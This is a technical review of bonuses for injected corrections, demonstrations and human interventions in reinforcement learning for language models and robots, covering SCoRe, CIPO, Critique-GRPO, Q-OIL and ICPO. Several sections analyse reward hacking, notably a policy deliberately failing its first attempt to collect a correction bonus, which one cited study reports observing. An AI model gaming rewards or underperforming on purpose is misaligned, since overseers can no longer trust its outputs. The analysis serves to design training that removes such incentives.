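*Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Critique-GRPO. The policy writes $n$ answers to a problem, and each earns 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. If at least one is correct, training continues as usual. If all of them fail, the policy writes a refinement of each one, given the problem, the failed answer and a critique of it. The grader scores the refinements, and $k$ of them join the failed answers in the group, with correct ones chosen first. The update then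 treats each of these refinements as an answer to the problem alone, without the failed answer or critique.

The paper's text describes the baseline as the mean reward of the first answers and refinements together, but the formula appears to subtract the maximum. With seven failures and one correct refinement, subtracting the mean gives the refinement an advantage of +0.875 and each failure −0.125. Subtracting the maximum gives 0 and −1, so the policy would learn to avoid its failures but learn nothing from the refinement. Zhang and colleagues almost certainly used the mean, because reweighting the refinements' tokens raised accuracy in their experiments, which could hardly have happened if correct refinements had zero advantage.

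Because they do not divide by the standard deviation, an explicit bonus of $b$ on the refinement would multiply this group's whole update by $1+b$, as in the earlier mean-centred groups.

Critique-GRPO already contains two implicit bonuses. The loss averages first answers and refinements separately, which gives a lone refinement the sevenfold weight described earlier. The refinements also get a ratio of their own, based on LUFFY's policy shaping:

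$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) + \gamma}, \qquad 0 < \gamma < 1.$$

Here $x$ is the problem without the failed answer or the critique. Critique-GRPO does not use the true importance ratio, although a developer can compute it for self-written text. For a token that the critique raised from 5% to 90%, as in the earlier example, the shaped ratio with LUFFY's $\gamma = 0.1$ gives about four times as large a gradient as the true ratio would. The extra weight is useful because these tokens are often the ones that fix the error, but the update no longer follows the true gradient of the expected reward.

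A refinement may also include a reply to the critique, such as an admission of a mistake. Training on the refinement without the critique could teach the policy to apologise for errors that nobody has pointed out.

### How much the refinements contribute

Zhang and colleagues tested three kinds of critique. One gives only the verdict that the answer is wrong, another adds the correct final answer, and the third is a step-by-step evaluation by another model. They applied all three to the 29% of training problems that a policy based on Qwen2.5-7B still failed in all four attempts after ordinary GRPO training. The policy produced a correct refinement for 55% of these problems with the step-by-step critique and 7% with the bare verdict. Adding the correct final answer to the verdict did not help.

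When a model writes the critique, its verdict also determines the reward. If the critic approves a flawed refinement, the wrong correction receives the full reward, as in the case described earlier.

The ablation adds the parts of the method one at a time, again on Qwen2.5-7B:

| Training | Average on eight benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 41.2% |
| Without the KL penalty | 42.7% |
| With one randomly chosen refinement | 43.3% |
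| With correct refinements preferred | 44.0% |
| With the shaped ratio | 47.1% |

The KL penalty discourages the model from moving away from a reference model. The scores in the second row match Dr. GRPO's on every benchmark. Because Dr. GRPO also removes two normalisations, this step may not isolate the effect of the KL penalty.

Adding refinements and choosing the correct ones raised the average by only 1.3 points. The shaped ratio added another 3.1, which again suggests that how tokens are weighted matters more than whether a correct answer is present. However, the benefit of shaping is less certain than the average suggests. Of those 3.1 points, 2.2 come from AMC 2023, a set of 40 competition problems, where the policy solved seven more than before. On Minerva, a larger set, accuracy fell from 41.0% to 36.8%.

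It is also unclear how much the policy gains from writing the refinements itself. On Qwen3-8B, with critiques that gave the correct final answer, the policy averaged 66.3% with its own refinements and 65.6% with a weaker model's, compared with 64.5% for Dr. GRPO without refinements. The policy can also write the critiques. It reached 68.1% with its own critiques and 68.3% with step-by-step critiques by another model.

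Training can still become unstable when the model writes the corrections itself. Zhang and colleagues add only a few refinements to each group because they found that the distribution shift could make entropy explode. In their reported runs, entropy rose sharply at first, when the refinements differed most from the policy's usual answers, and then fell as the policy learned from them.

### Leaving the failed answer in the prompt

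Ren, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Failures*, avoid the mismatch by training each correction with the same prompt that produced it. Their method, CIPO, runs two streams of training side by side. In one, the policy answers problems as in GRPO. In the other, it receives a problem together with one of its earlier answers and writes eight new ones. The loss for these is

$$-\lambda\, A'\, \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x, y_c),$$

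where $y_c$ is the earlier answer, $y'$ the new one and $\lambda$ the weight of the correction stream, set to 1. The advantage $A'$ compares the new answer with the other seven for the same prompt. The corrections are on-policy, need no shaped ratio and earn no bonus. In exchange, the policy learns directly only how to revise, and any improvement in its first answers has to come from what the two tasks share.

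Ren and colleagues found that indiscriminate training on failures could degrade the policy, and they added three rules to prevent this:

- **Replay ratio.** The correction stream also includes successful earlier answers, which the policy should leave correct. If it starts to spoil them, the share of successes rises. If it preserves them reliably, the share of failures can rise.
- **Penalty for spoiling.** A wrong answer written after a correct one earns $-\lambda_{\text{risk}}$ instead of 0.
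- **Medium difficulty.** The stream prefers problems that the policy solves some of the time, and it draws on the full set only when there are too few of these.

The penalty appears to have no effect under the paper's formulas. All eight answers in a group follow the same earlier answer. If that answer was correct, each new one earns either 1 or $-\lambda_{\text{risk}}$, and standardising the rewards removes the size of the gap between them, just as it removes an explicit bonus in an all-fail group. With six right and two wrong, the advantages are +0.58 and −1.73 whether the penalty is 0 or 10. The penalty would work if the code normalised over several prompts at once or didn't divide by the standard deviation.

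CIPO's preference for medium difficulty directs training away from problems the policy always fails. CIPO can therefore get more from partial success, but it does not replace injection.

On six mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-4B scored 64.4% with CIPO and 59.8% with GRPO, but CIPO generates twice as many answers per step. When GRPO generated the same number, 16 per problem, it reached 61.1%, which reduces the gain to 3.3 points. With CIPO, the model solved 85.6% of competition problems at least once in 32 attempts, compared with 78.3% with GRPO. CIPO also improved correction, raising accuracy on the mathematical part of CriticBench, a test of critique and correction, to 75.4% from 70.7% with GRPO. These results support training on corrections without a bonus.

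### A bonus for progress between two attempts

An earlier method, SCoRe, used an explicit bonus for self-correction. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) introduced it to teach a model to find its own mistakes without outside feedback. The model answers a problem, is told that there might be an error, whether or not there is one, and answers again. Before this training, Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy on 500 MATH problems fell from 52.6% on the first attempt to 41.4% on the second, mostly because the model replaced correct answers with wrong ones.

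Kumar and colleagues used supervised training on wrong answers from the original model, each paired with a correct one. The model got better at correcting these stored mistakes but worse at correcting the mistakes it made itself as training changed it. They concluded that both the first answer and the correction had to come from the current policy.

Reinforcement learning on the policy's own attempts led to a different failure, called behaviour collapse. When only correct second attempts were rewarded, accuracy rose on both attempts, but the gap between them did not widen, because the policy learned to give its best answer first and then repeat it. On the training problems, this strategy can earn as much reward as genuine correction, so the reward does not favour learning to correct.

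SCoRe discourages the collapse in two stages. In the first stage, only the second attempt earns a reward, and a strong KL penalty keeps first attempts close to those of the original model. The second stage rewards both attempts and gives the second one a progress bonus,

$$b = \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1),$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rewards for the two attempts and $\alpha$ is 10. Turning a wrong answer into a right one earns an extra 10, and turning a right answer into a wrong one costs 10. The bonus is explicit, but it is not source-based, since the policy earns it with text that it writes itself.

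### When it pays to fail first

A large reward for corrections could train the policy to make mistakes that it can then correct. Whether it does depends on which tokens receive credit for the bonus. Training can credit both the first attempt and the correction with the total reward, or credit each only with its own.

| First attempt, second attempt | Shared total | First attempt's own reward | Second attempt's own reward |
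|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, right | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| Right, right | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Right, wrong | −9 | 1 | −10 |

With a shared total, a policy that can solve the problem earns 11 by failing first and only 2 by answering correctly twice. The total is

$$r_1 + r_2 + \alpha(r_2 - r_1) = (1-\alpha)\,r_1 + (1+\alpha)\,r_2,$$

so a correct first answer lowers it whenever $\alpha$ is above 1. Kumar and colleagues recommend values in exactly this range. As an illustration, their trained model was right 60.0% of the time on the first attempt and 64.4% on the second, which would give an average total of 1.7. If it deliberately failed first and then solved 60% of the problems, its average total would be 6.6.

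With separate credit, a failed first attempt earns 0 instead of 1, so the policy gains nothing by failing first. SCoRe uses separate credit. Its main objective is written as a sum over both attempts, but according to an appendix, every experiment credited each attempt only with its own immediate reward.

There are also intermediate cases, in which the first attempt receives a fraction $\gamma$ of the second attempt's reward. Its return is then

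$$(1-\gamma\alpha)\,r_1 + \gamma(1+\alpha)\,r_2.$$

With $\alpha = 10$, a correct first answer counts against the policy once $\gamma$ exceeds 0.1. Kumar and colleagues tried $\gamma = 0.8$ with $\alpha = 1$, where a correct first answer still adds 0.2, and the policy collapsed into repeating its first answer. Sharing credit between the two answers therefore did not prevent the original problem. But because these settings still rewarded a correct first answer, the experiment could not test whether a policy learns to get the first answer wrong on purpose to earn the correction bonus.

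With separate credit, the term $-\alpha r_1$ acts as a baseline and has no effect on the average update, because $r_1$ is fixed before the second attempt begins. On average, the progress bonus therefore has the same effect as multiplying the second attempt's reward by 11, which strengthens it relative to the first attempt's reward and the KL penalty. The bonus does not make spoiling a correct answer worse than failing to fix a wrong one, because a right second attempt earns 11 more than a wrong one whether the first attempt was right or wrong.

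Individual updates can still penalize correct answers. Suppose the policy samples eight pairs of attempts, seven of them right both times and one wrong then right. If the baseline for each pair is the mean reward of the other seven, the second attempt gets an advantage of +10 in the corrected pair and −1.43 in each of the others. These effects cancel over many samples, but they add noise. Computing the baseline from pairs with the same first attempt would remove that noise.

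If an injected correction enters the batch as a separate answer to the bare prompt, its bonus does not reinforce the failed rollout. But if one trajectory contains both a mistake and its correction, and all its tokens share one advantage, the bonus reinforces the mistake too.

### What the progress bonus added

Kumar and colleagues removed parts of SCoRe in turn and measured accuracy on the same 500 problems:

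| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 |
| Without the progress bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% | +2.6 |
| Without the first stage | 59.2% | 61.4% | +2.2 |
| Trained on single attempts only | 61.8% | 59.4% | −2.4 |

The bonus raised second-attempt accuracy by 1.8 points, or nine problems. This is the most direct evidence that an explicit progress bonus helps, but it is weak because it comes from one comparison on one model, and the difference is small enough to be due to chance. First-attempt accuracy was 60.0% with and without the bonus, as separate credit would predict, so there is no sign that the policy learned to fail first.

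Without the bonus, the policy still improved between attempts, so the first stage and the training on two attempts accounted for much of the improvement. The first stage mattered about as much as the bonus.

Most of SCoRe's gain in self-correction came from leaving correct answers alone. The original model's accuracy fell by 11.2 points from the first attempt to the second, while the trained model's rose by 4.4 points, an improvement of 15.6 points. The share of problems on which the model changed a correct answer to a wrong one fell from 15.8% to 1.4%, which accounts for 14.4 of those points. The share on which it fixed a wrong answer rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%, though the trained model had fewer wrong answers to fix.

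On the HumanEval code benchmark, by contrast, training improved only Gemini 1.0 Pro's second attempt. Its second-attempt accuracy rose from 56.7% to 64.6%, while its first-attempt accuracy fell from 53.7% to 52.4%. The drop is about two problems and does not indicate that the model failed on purpose.

### Small models and the penalty on first attempts

SCoRe's first stage requires a policy that can change its second answer without changing its first. Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025) found in *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* that small models may lack this ability. When they applied the first stage to Qwen2.5-1.5B, the KL penalty on first attempts grew out of control and the reward fell to zero.

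They attribute the failure to the model giving nearly the same answer twice. When its second answer was wrong, it was almost identical to the first in 93% of cases, compared with 32% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Any update that improved the second answer therefore also changed the first, which incurred the penalty. Two checks support this explanation. Training was stable without the penalty, and it was also stable with a strong penalty after Cho and colleagues had fine-tuned the model to make its two answers differ. The failure occurred in the first stage, which does not include the progress bonus, so it concerns SCoRe's regularisation.

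Cho and colleagues were also concerned that a reward for improvement would encourage worse first answers. Their own method, CoCoS, drops the KL penalty that singles out first attempts and trains both attempts on one shared return:

$$R = \gamma\, r_1 + (r_2 - r_1),$$

with $\gamma = 0.5$. The rewards are the fraction of unit tests that each program passes, so partial improvements count.

This return equals $r_2 - 0.5\,r_1$. A failed program followed by a perfect one gives a return of 1, while two perfect programs give 0.5. CoCoS therefore keeps some incentive to fail first, although it is much weaker than the incentive under a shared total with $\alpha = 10$. The incentive would disappear at $\gamma = 1$, because only the second program would count, and values of $\gamma$ above 1 would reward a good first program.

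A model that rarely changes its answer cannot gain by deliberately failing its first attempt. Before training, Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 43.8% of problems on its first attempt in a simple prompting test and fixed a wrong answer on only 1.4%. If it repeated every answer, its average return, counting only complete solutions, would be about 0.22. To do better by failing deliberately, it would need to get more than 22% of its second answers right after a failure. It could do that only by learning to correct, so the incentive might grow as training succeeds. But Cho and colleagues report that CoCoS improved first answers as well as corrections, which suggests that the incentive did not dominate in their runs.

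### A later test with the same bonus

Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, reimplemented SCoRe on Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B, with both stages and $\alpha = 10$, as a comparison for their own method. In their test, which measures something different from the original study, the model answers a question, sees an argument against its answer, and then gives a final answer.

Averaged over nine benchmarks and three training runs, with each model arguing against itself, the results were:

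| Training | Qwen3-8B, final answer | Gemma-2 9B, final answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 19.9% |
| Reward for a single correct answer | 50.1% | 23.1% |
| Revision without SCoRe's stages or bonus | 50.8% | 28.5% |
| SCoRe | 53.2% | 31.5% |
| Abbasloo and Cheng's method | 55.9% | 37.8% |

SCoRe did better than the simpler revision training on both models. The two methods also differ in their training stages and KL penalties, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the bonus.

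The gain did not carry over to arguments from other models. When every version of Qwen3-8B received the same first answers and the same counterarguments by Gemini-3.8-flash, the SCoRe version scored 51.6% and the untrained model 52.3%. With counterarguments by Claude-Haiku-4.5, the scores were 49.3% and 49.4%. In a wider test with 17 sources of counterarguments, the SCoRe version kept a correct answer against a wrong argument 49.1% of the time, compared with 53.3% for the untrained model. The penalty of 10 for spoiling a correct answer evidently did not teach the model to defend one. During SCoRe training, the model sees only a fixed instruction to look again, so it never had to judge an argument.

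Abbasloo and Cheng also measured first-answer accuracy, which would show whether the policy had learned to get its first answer wrong. On Qwen3-8B, SCoRe raised this accuracy from 53.3% to 55.3%, a larger gain than from training for a single correct answer. On Gemma-2 9B, SCoRe raised it from 27.0% to 32.9%, but the other trained versions reached roughly 37%. Results varied widely between runs, and 4.8% to 5.4% of first answers during SCoRe training had an invalid format, compared with less than 2% for every other method.

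An invalid answer is an easy way to fail, so the Gemma results are consistent with a weak incentive to fail on the first attempt. The description of the reimplementation allows for such an incentive. It specifies separate rewards for each attempt "with no discounting across turns", which could mean that each attempt receives only its own reward or that the first also receives the second's full reward. A simpler explanation is that the first stage took up half of the training and kept first answers close to those of the original model.

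They do confirm the exploit. In their own code, they saw policies degrade their first answers, though they do not specify which reward caused it. The reward in their final method removes the incentive to do this. Both answers share one return, which includes 1 for a correct first answer and 1 for a correct final answer, or 2 for the final answer if the first answer and the counterargument were both wrong. Leaving aside a smaller reward for judging the argument correctly, two right answers earn 2, and a wrong answer followed by a right one earns at most 2. First-answer accuracy did not fall in these runs. A shared return can therefore include a bonus for corrections without encouraging wrong first answers, as long as the bonus is no larger than the reward for being right the first time.

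## Bonuses for demonstrations and human interventions in robot learning

Robot learning used injected samples years before language-model training did. A robot that moves at random almost never plugs in a connector or opens a door, so researchers added human behaviour to its training data, and some gave that behaviour extra reward. This behaviour is either a demonstration, in which a person performs the whole task, or an intervention, in which a person takes control from a robot that is going wrong.

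Many of these methods differ from GRPO in that they learn a value function, also called a critic. The critic estimates the future reward $Q(s,a)$ from taking action $a$ in state $s$, and training moves this estimate towards the target

$$r + \gamma\, Q(s',a'),$$

where $r$ is the reward for the step, $s'$ the next state, $a'$ the action the policy would take there and $\gamma$ the discount factor. The policy then shifts towards actions with high estimates. The target depends only on what follows the recorded action, so a one-step critic can learn from stored human actions without an importance ratio. But each estimate builds on the next one, so a bonus at one step can also raise the estimates for earlier steps.

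### Two early designs

Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*, trained a simulated five-fingered hand to move a ball, hammer a nail, open a door and turn a pen, with 25 demonstrations per task. Their method, DAPG, starts with supervised training on the demonstrations. It then adds them to every policy-gradient update with the weight

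$$w_k = 0.1 \times 0.95^k \times \max A,$$

where $k$ counts the updates and $\max A$ is the largest advantage among the policy's own actions in that update. This is an implicit bonus, because the demonstrations receive no reward. A more natural weight would be the demonstrated action's own advantage, but estimating that would take extra rollouts or further assumptions.

Rajeswaran and colleagues decay the weight on demonstrations because the demonstrated actions are at first at least as good as the policy's own, but once the two are comparable, continuing to weight them would bias the gradient. The factor $0.95^k$ halves about every 13.5 updates. On the ball task, the policy reached 90% success after 52 updates, when the factor had fallen to 7%. This took the equivalent of 5.8 hours of robot time, while training with a hand-designed reward and no demonstrations took 98 hours. Because DAPG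 also had a supervised start, the comparison does not show how much the decay contributed.

A later experiment supports their reasoning more directly. In *ReF-HIL*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm to route two cables, with and without a permanent penalty for departing from a reference policy learned from successful human behaviour. After about 70 minutes, the robot succeeded 90% of the time without the penalty and 45% with it. The reference policy reached 65% in a separate run. These numbers are uncertain because each variant was run only once, but they suggest that permanent imitation can make a policy perform worse than the behaviour it imitates.

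*SQIL* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2019) uses no task reward. Its explicit reward depends only on whether a step came from a demonstration, which earns 1, or from the agent, which earns 0. Each batch contains equal numbers of both.

SQIL's critic spreads this reward by raising the value of states from which the agent can get back to a demonstrated state, so an agent that has drifted off course learns to return. Ordinary imitation gives no such guidance. The reward also decays without a schedule. Once the agent behaves like the expert, the critic trains on the same steps with reward 1 half the time and 0 half the time, so their effective reward falls to one half. Reddy and colleagues report that this does no harm if training stops when the critic's loss reaches its minimum.

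Nishio, Kuyoshi and colleagues (2020) criticise the constant reward in *Discriminator Soft Actor Critic without Extrinsic Rewards*. If the agent starts far from any demonstrated state, almost every reward around it is zero, and its starting state gains value only after the agent happens to wander near a demonstration. Discounting also reduces that value, since with $\gamma = 0.99$ a reward 200 steps away is worth only 13% as much.

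Their alternative trains a classifier to recognise expert behaviour and rewards any behaviour that resembles it, regardless of who produced it. The derived reward still includes a constant bonus for demonstrated steps, and they found that training was stable only when this bonus was very small. With four demonstrations per task, the method outperformed SQIL on all four simulated control tasks after they corrected how it valued the end of an episode. It can be slower on simple tasks because it must also learn the reward.

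### A bonus for taking over from the robot

Unlike demonstrations, which show success from the start, interventions begin in the middle of a failure. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces HIL-SERL, the usual baseline for learning from interventions. HIL-SERL trains its critic on both the robot's steps and the person's. The reward is positive for completing the task and zero otherwise, with no bonus for human steps.

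Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) add that bonus in *Q-OIL*. They first studied how people intervene, using eight participants who each supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. The participants tended to step in after progress had stalled, not immediately after a bad action. The average action in their corrections left the robot needing about 3.2 times as many steps to finish as the best action would have, compared with 1.9 times for actions in prepared demonstrations. Depending on the participant, the human's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections.

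These results are evidence against treating corrections as answers to copy exactly. Q-OIL instead gives each human-controlled step a small explicit bonus $b$ to draw the robot's exploration towards the places where people steered it. It also keeps a weak imitation loss on the human actions.

With a single critic, the bonus can reward the mistake that made the person step in. Suppose success pays 1, $\gamma$ is 0.99, and a robot can finish a task without help in 10 steps. Its first action is then worth $0.99^9 = 0.91$. If it starts with a mistake instead, it stalls for five steps, and then a person takes over and finishes in 20 more. Without a bonus, that first action is worth $0.99^{24} = 0.79$. A bonus of 0.025 on each human step adds

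$$0.025\,(0.99^5 + 0.99^6 + \dots + 0.99^{24}) = 0.43,$$

which raises the value of the mistake to 1.22. Any bonus above about 0.0074 is enough to make the mistake look better than success without help.

The critic's target uses the action that the policy would choose next, so the bonus propagates back in full only if the policy would choose the human's actions after the mistake. The bonus trains the policy to choose them. The critic's value estimates then include bonuses that the robot will never receive, because it earns none when it takes those actions itself. The resulting incentive resembles the one in self-correction, where a shared return can encourage a model to fail first.

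Q-OIL prevents this with two critics. The task critic learns from the task reward alone, and the optimistic critic adds the bonus but takes its estimate of the future from the task critic:

$$\begin{aligned}
Q_{\text{task}}(s,a) &\leftarrow r + \gamma\, Q_{\text{task}}(s',a'),\\
Q_{\text{opt}}(s,a) &\leftarrow r + b\,\mathbf{1}[\text{human step}] + \gamma\, Q_{\text{task}}(s',a').
\end{aligned}$$

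The policy follows the optimistic critic. In the example, the value of the mistake returns to 0.79, and each human action gets the bonus once, without the bonuses of later steps. Teegavarapu and colleagues also tested the split on a 20-by-20 grid, where an agent had to reach a goal with help from an imperfect expert. With one critic, the bonus spread to all the visited states and the agent got stuck, whereas with two critics the estimates rose steadily towards the goal.

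The separation is incomplete because a neural network's estimates for similar states and actions change together. Some of the bonus therefore reaches steps that resemble the human's, which Teegavarapu and colleagues consider useful for exploration.

They also argue that the bonus fades by itself, because people intervene less as the robot improves and bonus steps become a smaller share of the stored data. The bonus does fade for human actions that the robot adopts, since its own copies get no bonus. A human action that the robot never repeats in the same state would keep its full bonus, apart from the effect of the network's generalisation. A small $b$ limits the effect of such a bonus. If success earns a reward of 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, a bonus of 0.025 can offset a delay of only two or three steps near the goal.

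### Results with simulated and real people

For large-scale tests, Teegavarapu and colleagues built a simulated supervisor that is more likely to intervene when the robot's recent progress has stalled. They then had four people supervise six training methods on two simulated tasks, in 48 runs. The six methods ranked in the same order with the simulated supervisor as with the real people. The simulated supervisor was much less accurate at predicting individual decisions, and only 17.5% of the interventions it predicted in held-out data matched real ones.

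Q-OIL performed best with both kinds of supervisor. It also performed best on three tasks with a real robot arm and one human supervisor, where it had 10–50% higher success than the baselines and needed almost 30% less human effort. Its lead was largest when the corrections were poor. With a perfect expert, most methods reached high success rates and plain imitation was competitive.

Q-OIL also differs from some of those baselines in its imitation loss. Comparing it with a version where $b = 0$ isolates the effect of the explicit bonus, because Q-OIL then becomes ordinary reinforcement learning plus imitation of the interventions. Teegavarapu and colleagues compared $b = 0.1$ with $b = 0$ on a two-armed robot controlled by a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and instructions into movements.

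| Task | Success, no bonus | Success, with bonus | Human-controlled steps in training, no bonus | Human-controlled steps in training, with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket | 0% | 50% | 25.2% | 18.1% |
| Pour coffee beans from a test tube | 30% | 70% | 23.8% | 10.7% |

The bottle result comes from 30 test episodes, so luck in testing cannot explain it, though differences between training runs might. The coffee result comes from only 10 episodes and is much weaker. The experiment supports an explicit bonus on human steps. It does not show how such a bonus would affect a large model's weights, because the large model was frozen throughout and a small added network learned corrections to its movements.

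A sweep of bonus sizes on simulated tasks supports the split into two critics. With two critics, success was stable for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, but with a single critic it fell as the bonus grew. Teegavarapu and colleagues used a bonus of 0.025 for most simulation experiments.

### Penalising the mistake

Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) introduced an earlier method, *RLIF*, which gives a reward of −1 to the step just before a person intervenes and 0 to every other step, with no task reward. They reason that people often recognise a mistake more easily than they correct it. For example, a safety driver might brake hard just before a collision, but the car should learn to avoid that situation rather than copy the braking.

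The backward spread of value helps here because it lowers the estimates for the steps that led to the mistake. In the earlier example, the mistake would be worth $-0.99^4 = -0.96$ and the successful route 0, no matter how clumsy the rescue was. RLIF can therefore improve on a poor human corrector, and in the paper's simulations it performed two to three times as well on average as the best imitation methods.

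However, the penalty is informative only if people intervene at the right moments. Participants in the study by Teegavarapu and colleagues usually waited until the robot had stalled, so the step before the takeover may not have been the one that caused the problem. When real people supervised the training, RLIF failed to learn within the 8,000 to 12,000 steps allowed.

Even without a bonus, a rescue can raise the value of the mistake before it, because the reward for finishing the task propagates back to earlier actions. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) corrects this with a method called PACT. A model trained on demonstrations estimates task progress and marks the steps before a human takeover where progress went backwards. If the critic rates the robot's action at the takeover above the human's, PACT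 subtracts the difference from the targets for those steps, with most weight on the last ones.

PACT averaged 82.5% success over five real-robot tasks, compared with 58.0% for HIL-SERL. PACT also trains the policy directly towards human actions and away from the actions they replaced, so the corrected values alone do not explain the gain. *ReF-HIL* uses a related correction that ranks up to ten robot actions before each takeover below an action learned from successful human behaviour.

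The size of any lead over HIL-SERL depends heavily on the set-up. HIL-SERL's developers reported nearly perfect success on most tasks after 1 to 2.5 hours of training. It averaged 58% success in the PACT study and about 5% in the ReF-HIL study. In *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), it averaged 84%, with people controlling 54% of the steps.

Lin and colleagues replace most human help with automatic assistance, which a second learned controller can request. They penalize this controller for each request and for long periods of assistance. A bonus would be counterproductive here because the controller could collect it by requesting help unnecessarily.

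### The same fault in a language model

GRPO has no critic to carry a bonus from one trajectory to another. But if one trajectory contains both the policy's error and the correction, a bonus applied to the whole trajectory also rewards the error, as with self-correction.

Suppose a language-model agent writes 700 tokens that lead to a dead end, and a person then takes over and completes the task in 300. If the group also contains seven failures, a bonus of 1 under mean-centring doubles the reinforcement of the agent's 700 tokens. Under standardisation the bonus cancels, so those tokens get an advantage of +2.65 with or without it.

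The remedy is to mask the opening by giving its tokens zero weight in the policy loss while keeping them in the context. The policy then learns what to do after such an error without learning to make it. The mask should cover everything from the first error to the takeover, because people often step in late. If the first error is hard to locate, masking the whole opening is safer, although this reinforces none of its sound steps. In the partial corrections discussed earlier, by contrast, the teacher removes the error and keeps only the sound beginning.

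Masking the erroneous tokens does not teach the policy to avoid the error, because they then receive no advantage, positive or negative. Other failed rollouts may discourage the error if they contain it too. Otherwise, the developer needs a separate penalty on those tokens, similar to RLIF's.

Masking the policy loss is also not enough if a language model trains with PPO and a critic. A critic trained on the reward plus the bonus assigns high values to the states after the error, so later rollouts that enter those states can receive positive advantages. Q-OIL's solution should work here too, in principle. The critic would learn from the task reward alone, and the bonus would be added only to the advantages of the correction's own tokens.

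## Choosing the size, conditions and duration of a bonus

A developer who adds a bonus for injected samples has to choose its size, which samples qualify and when in training it ends. Experiments with ICPO†, a method for mathematical reasoning, test an explicit bonus directly, but with only one size and one schedule. Three other methods, MENTOR, CHORD and BEPA, use no explicit bonus, but their experiments give indirect evidence on the same choices because they vary the weight of outside samples or the condition for using them.

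### An explicit bonus that decays linearly

*Think Outside the Policy* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) injects answers that the policy writes with a worked example in its prompt. The method, ICPO, first samples eight ordinary rollouts for a problem. The policy then writes one more answer after reading a randomly chosen problem and solution from the MATH training set. The example contains no hint about the current problem, so it is much weaker help than a critique or a reference solution. If the extra answer is correct, it replaces a random one of the eight rollouts, and the policy trains on it as an answer to the prompt without the example.

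ICPO itself pays no explicit bonus. The variant ICPO† adds one to the injected answer's reward at training step $t$:

$$b_t = \alpha\Big(1 - \frac{t}{T}\Big), \qquad \alpha = 1,\; T = 400.$$

A correct injected answer therefore earns 2 at the start of training, 1.5 halfway through and 1 at the end.

Huang and colleagues restrict the bonus to an "expert region", which they define as the answers that were written with an example in the prompt and earn a reward of at least 1. The grader gives only 0 or 1, so these are the correct answers written with an example. The bonus is source-based, because the algorithm adds it only when it inserts one of these answers, and the policy's unaided rollouts cannot enter the region even when they are correct.

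ICPO† standardises all eight rewards together. As shown earlier, the bonus then has no effect if the other seven rollouts fail, and it gives the policy's own correct answers a negative advantage if all seven succeed. The size of the bonus cancels in both cases, so the decay does not reduce this negative advantage. The table lists the advantage of the injected answer first, then that of each of the policy's own correct answers.

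| Step | Bonus | Three correct, four wrong | All seven correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | +1.98, +0.54 | +2.65, −0.38 |
| 200 | 0.5 | +1.61, +0.75 | +2.65, −0.38 |
| 360 | 0.1 | +1.14, +0.95 | +2.65, −0.38 |
| 399 | 0.0025 | +1.00, +1.00 | +2.65, −0.38 |
| 400 | 0 | +1.00, +1.00 | 0, 0 |

The bonus fades as intended in mixed groups, but in all-correct groups, which become more common as the policy improves, it keeps its full effect until it is exactly zero. The table assumes that ICPO's code follows the published formula. The code may instead leave out the division, as LUFFY's experiments did, since ICPO borrows much of LUFFY's set-up. The advantage of the policy's own answers in an all-correct group would then start at −0.13 and fade along with the bonus.

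A second feature of ICPO limits how much of the bonus reaches the injected text. Like LUFFY, it passes the importance ratio $\rho$ through a shaping function, here $\rho/(\rho + 0.01)$. The ratio compares a token's probability without the worked example to its probability with it. Differentiating the shaped ratio multiplies the token's ordinary gradient by

$$\frac{0.01\,\rho}{(\rho + 0.01)^2}.$$

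If the example makes no difference to a token, $\rho$ is 1 and the factor is about 0.0098, so the token gets roughly one hundredth of the gradient it would get in an ordinary rollout with the same advantage. The factor peaks at 0.25, for tokens that the example made a hundred times more likely.

In the mixed group at step 0, the bonus raises the injected answer's advantage by 0.98, but this adds only about 0.01 to the push on a typical token of that answer. It also lowers the advantage of each of the policy's three correct answers by 0.46, and the push on their tokens is not scaled down in the same way. For most tokens, the bonus therefore mainly weakens the reinforcement of the policy's own correct answers.

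### What the bonus added to ICPO

Huang and colleagues trained five models with and without the bonus. The mathematics scores are averages over six benchmarks. The general scores are averages over three multiple-choice tests: ARC-C (school science), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) and MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects).

| Model and tests | GRPO | ICPO | ICPO† |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, mathematics | 48.4% | 52.5% | 51.4% |
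| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 63.5% | 65.7% | 65.0% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, mathematics | 49.0% | 51.0% | 49.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | 43.4% | 53.2% | 53.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 12.8% | 13.9% | 14.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, general | 59.0% | 57.1% | 59.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, general | 72.9% | 74.3% | 75.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, general | 50.4% | 51.6% | 52.8% |

Injection without a bonus beat GRPO in mathematics on all five models. Adding the bonus lowered the mathematics score on three models by 0.7 to 1.5 points and raised it on the other two by 0.2 and 0.5 points. These differences are small and the scores have no error bars, so the bonus probably had no reliable effect on mathematics.

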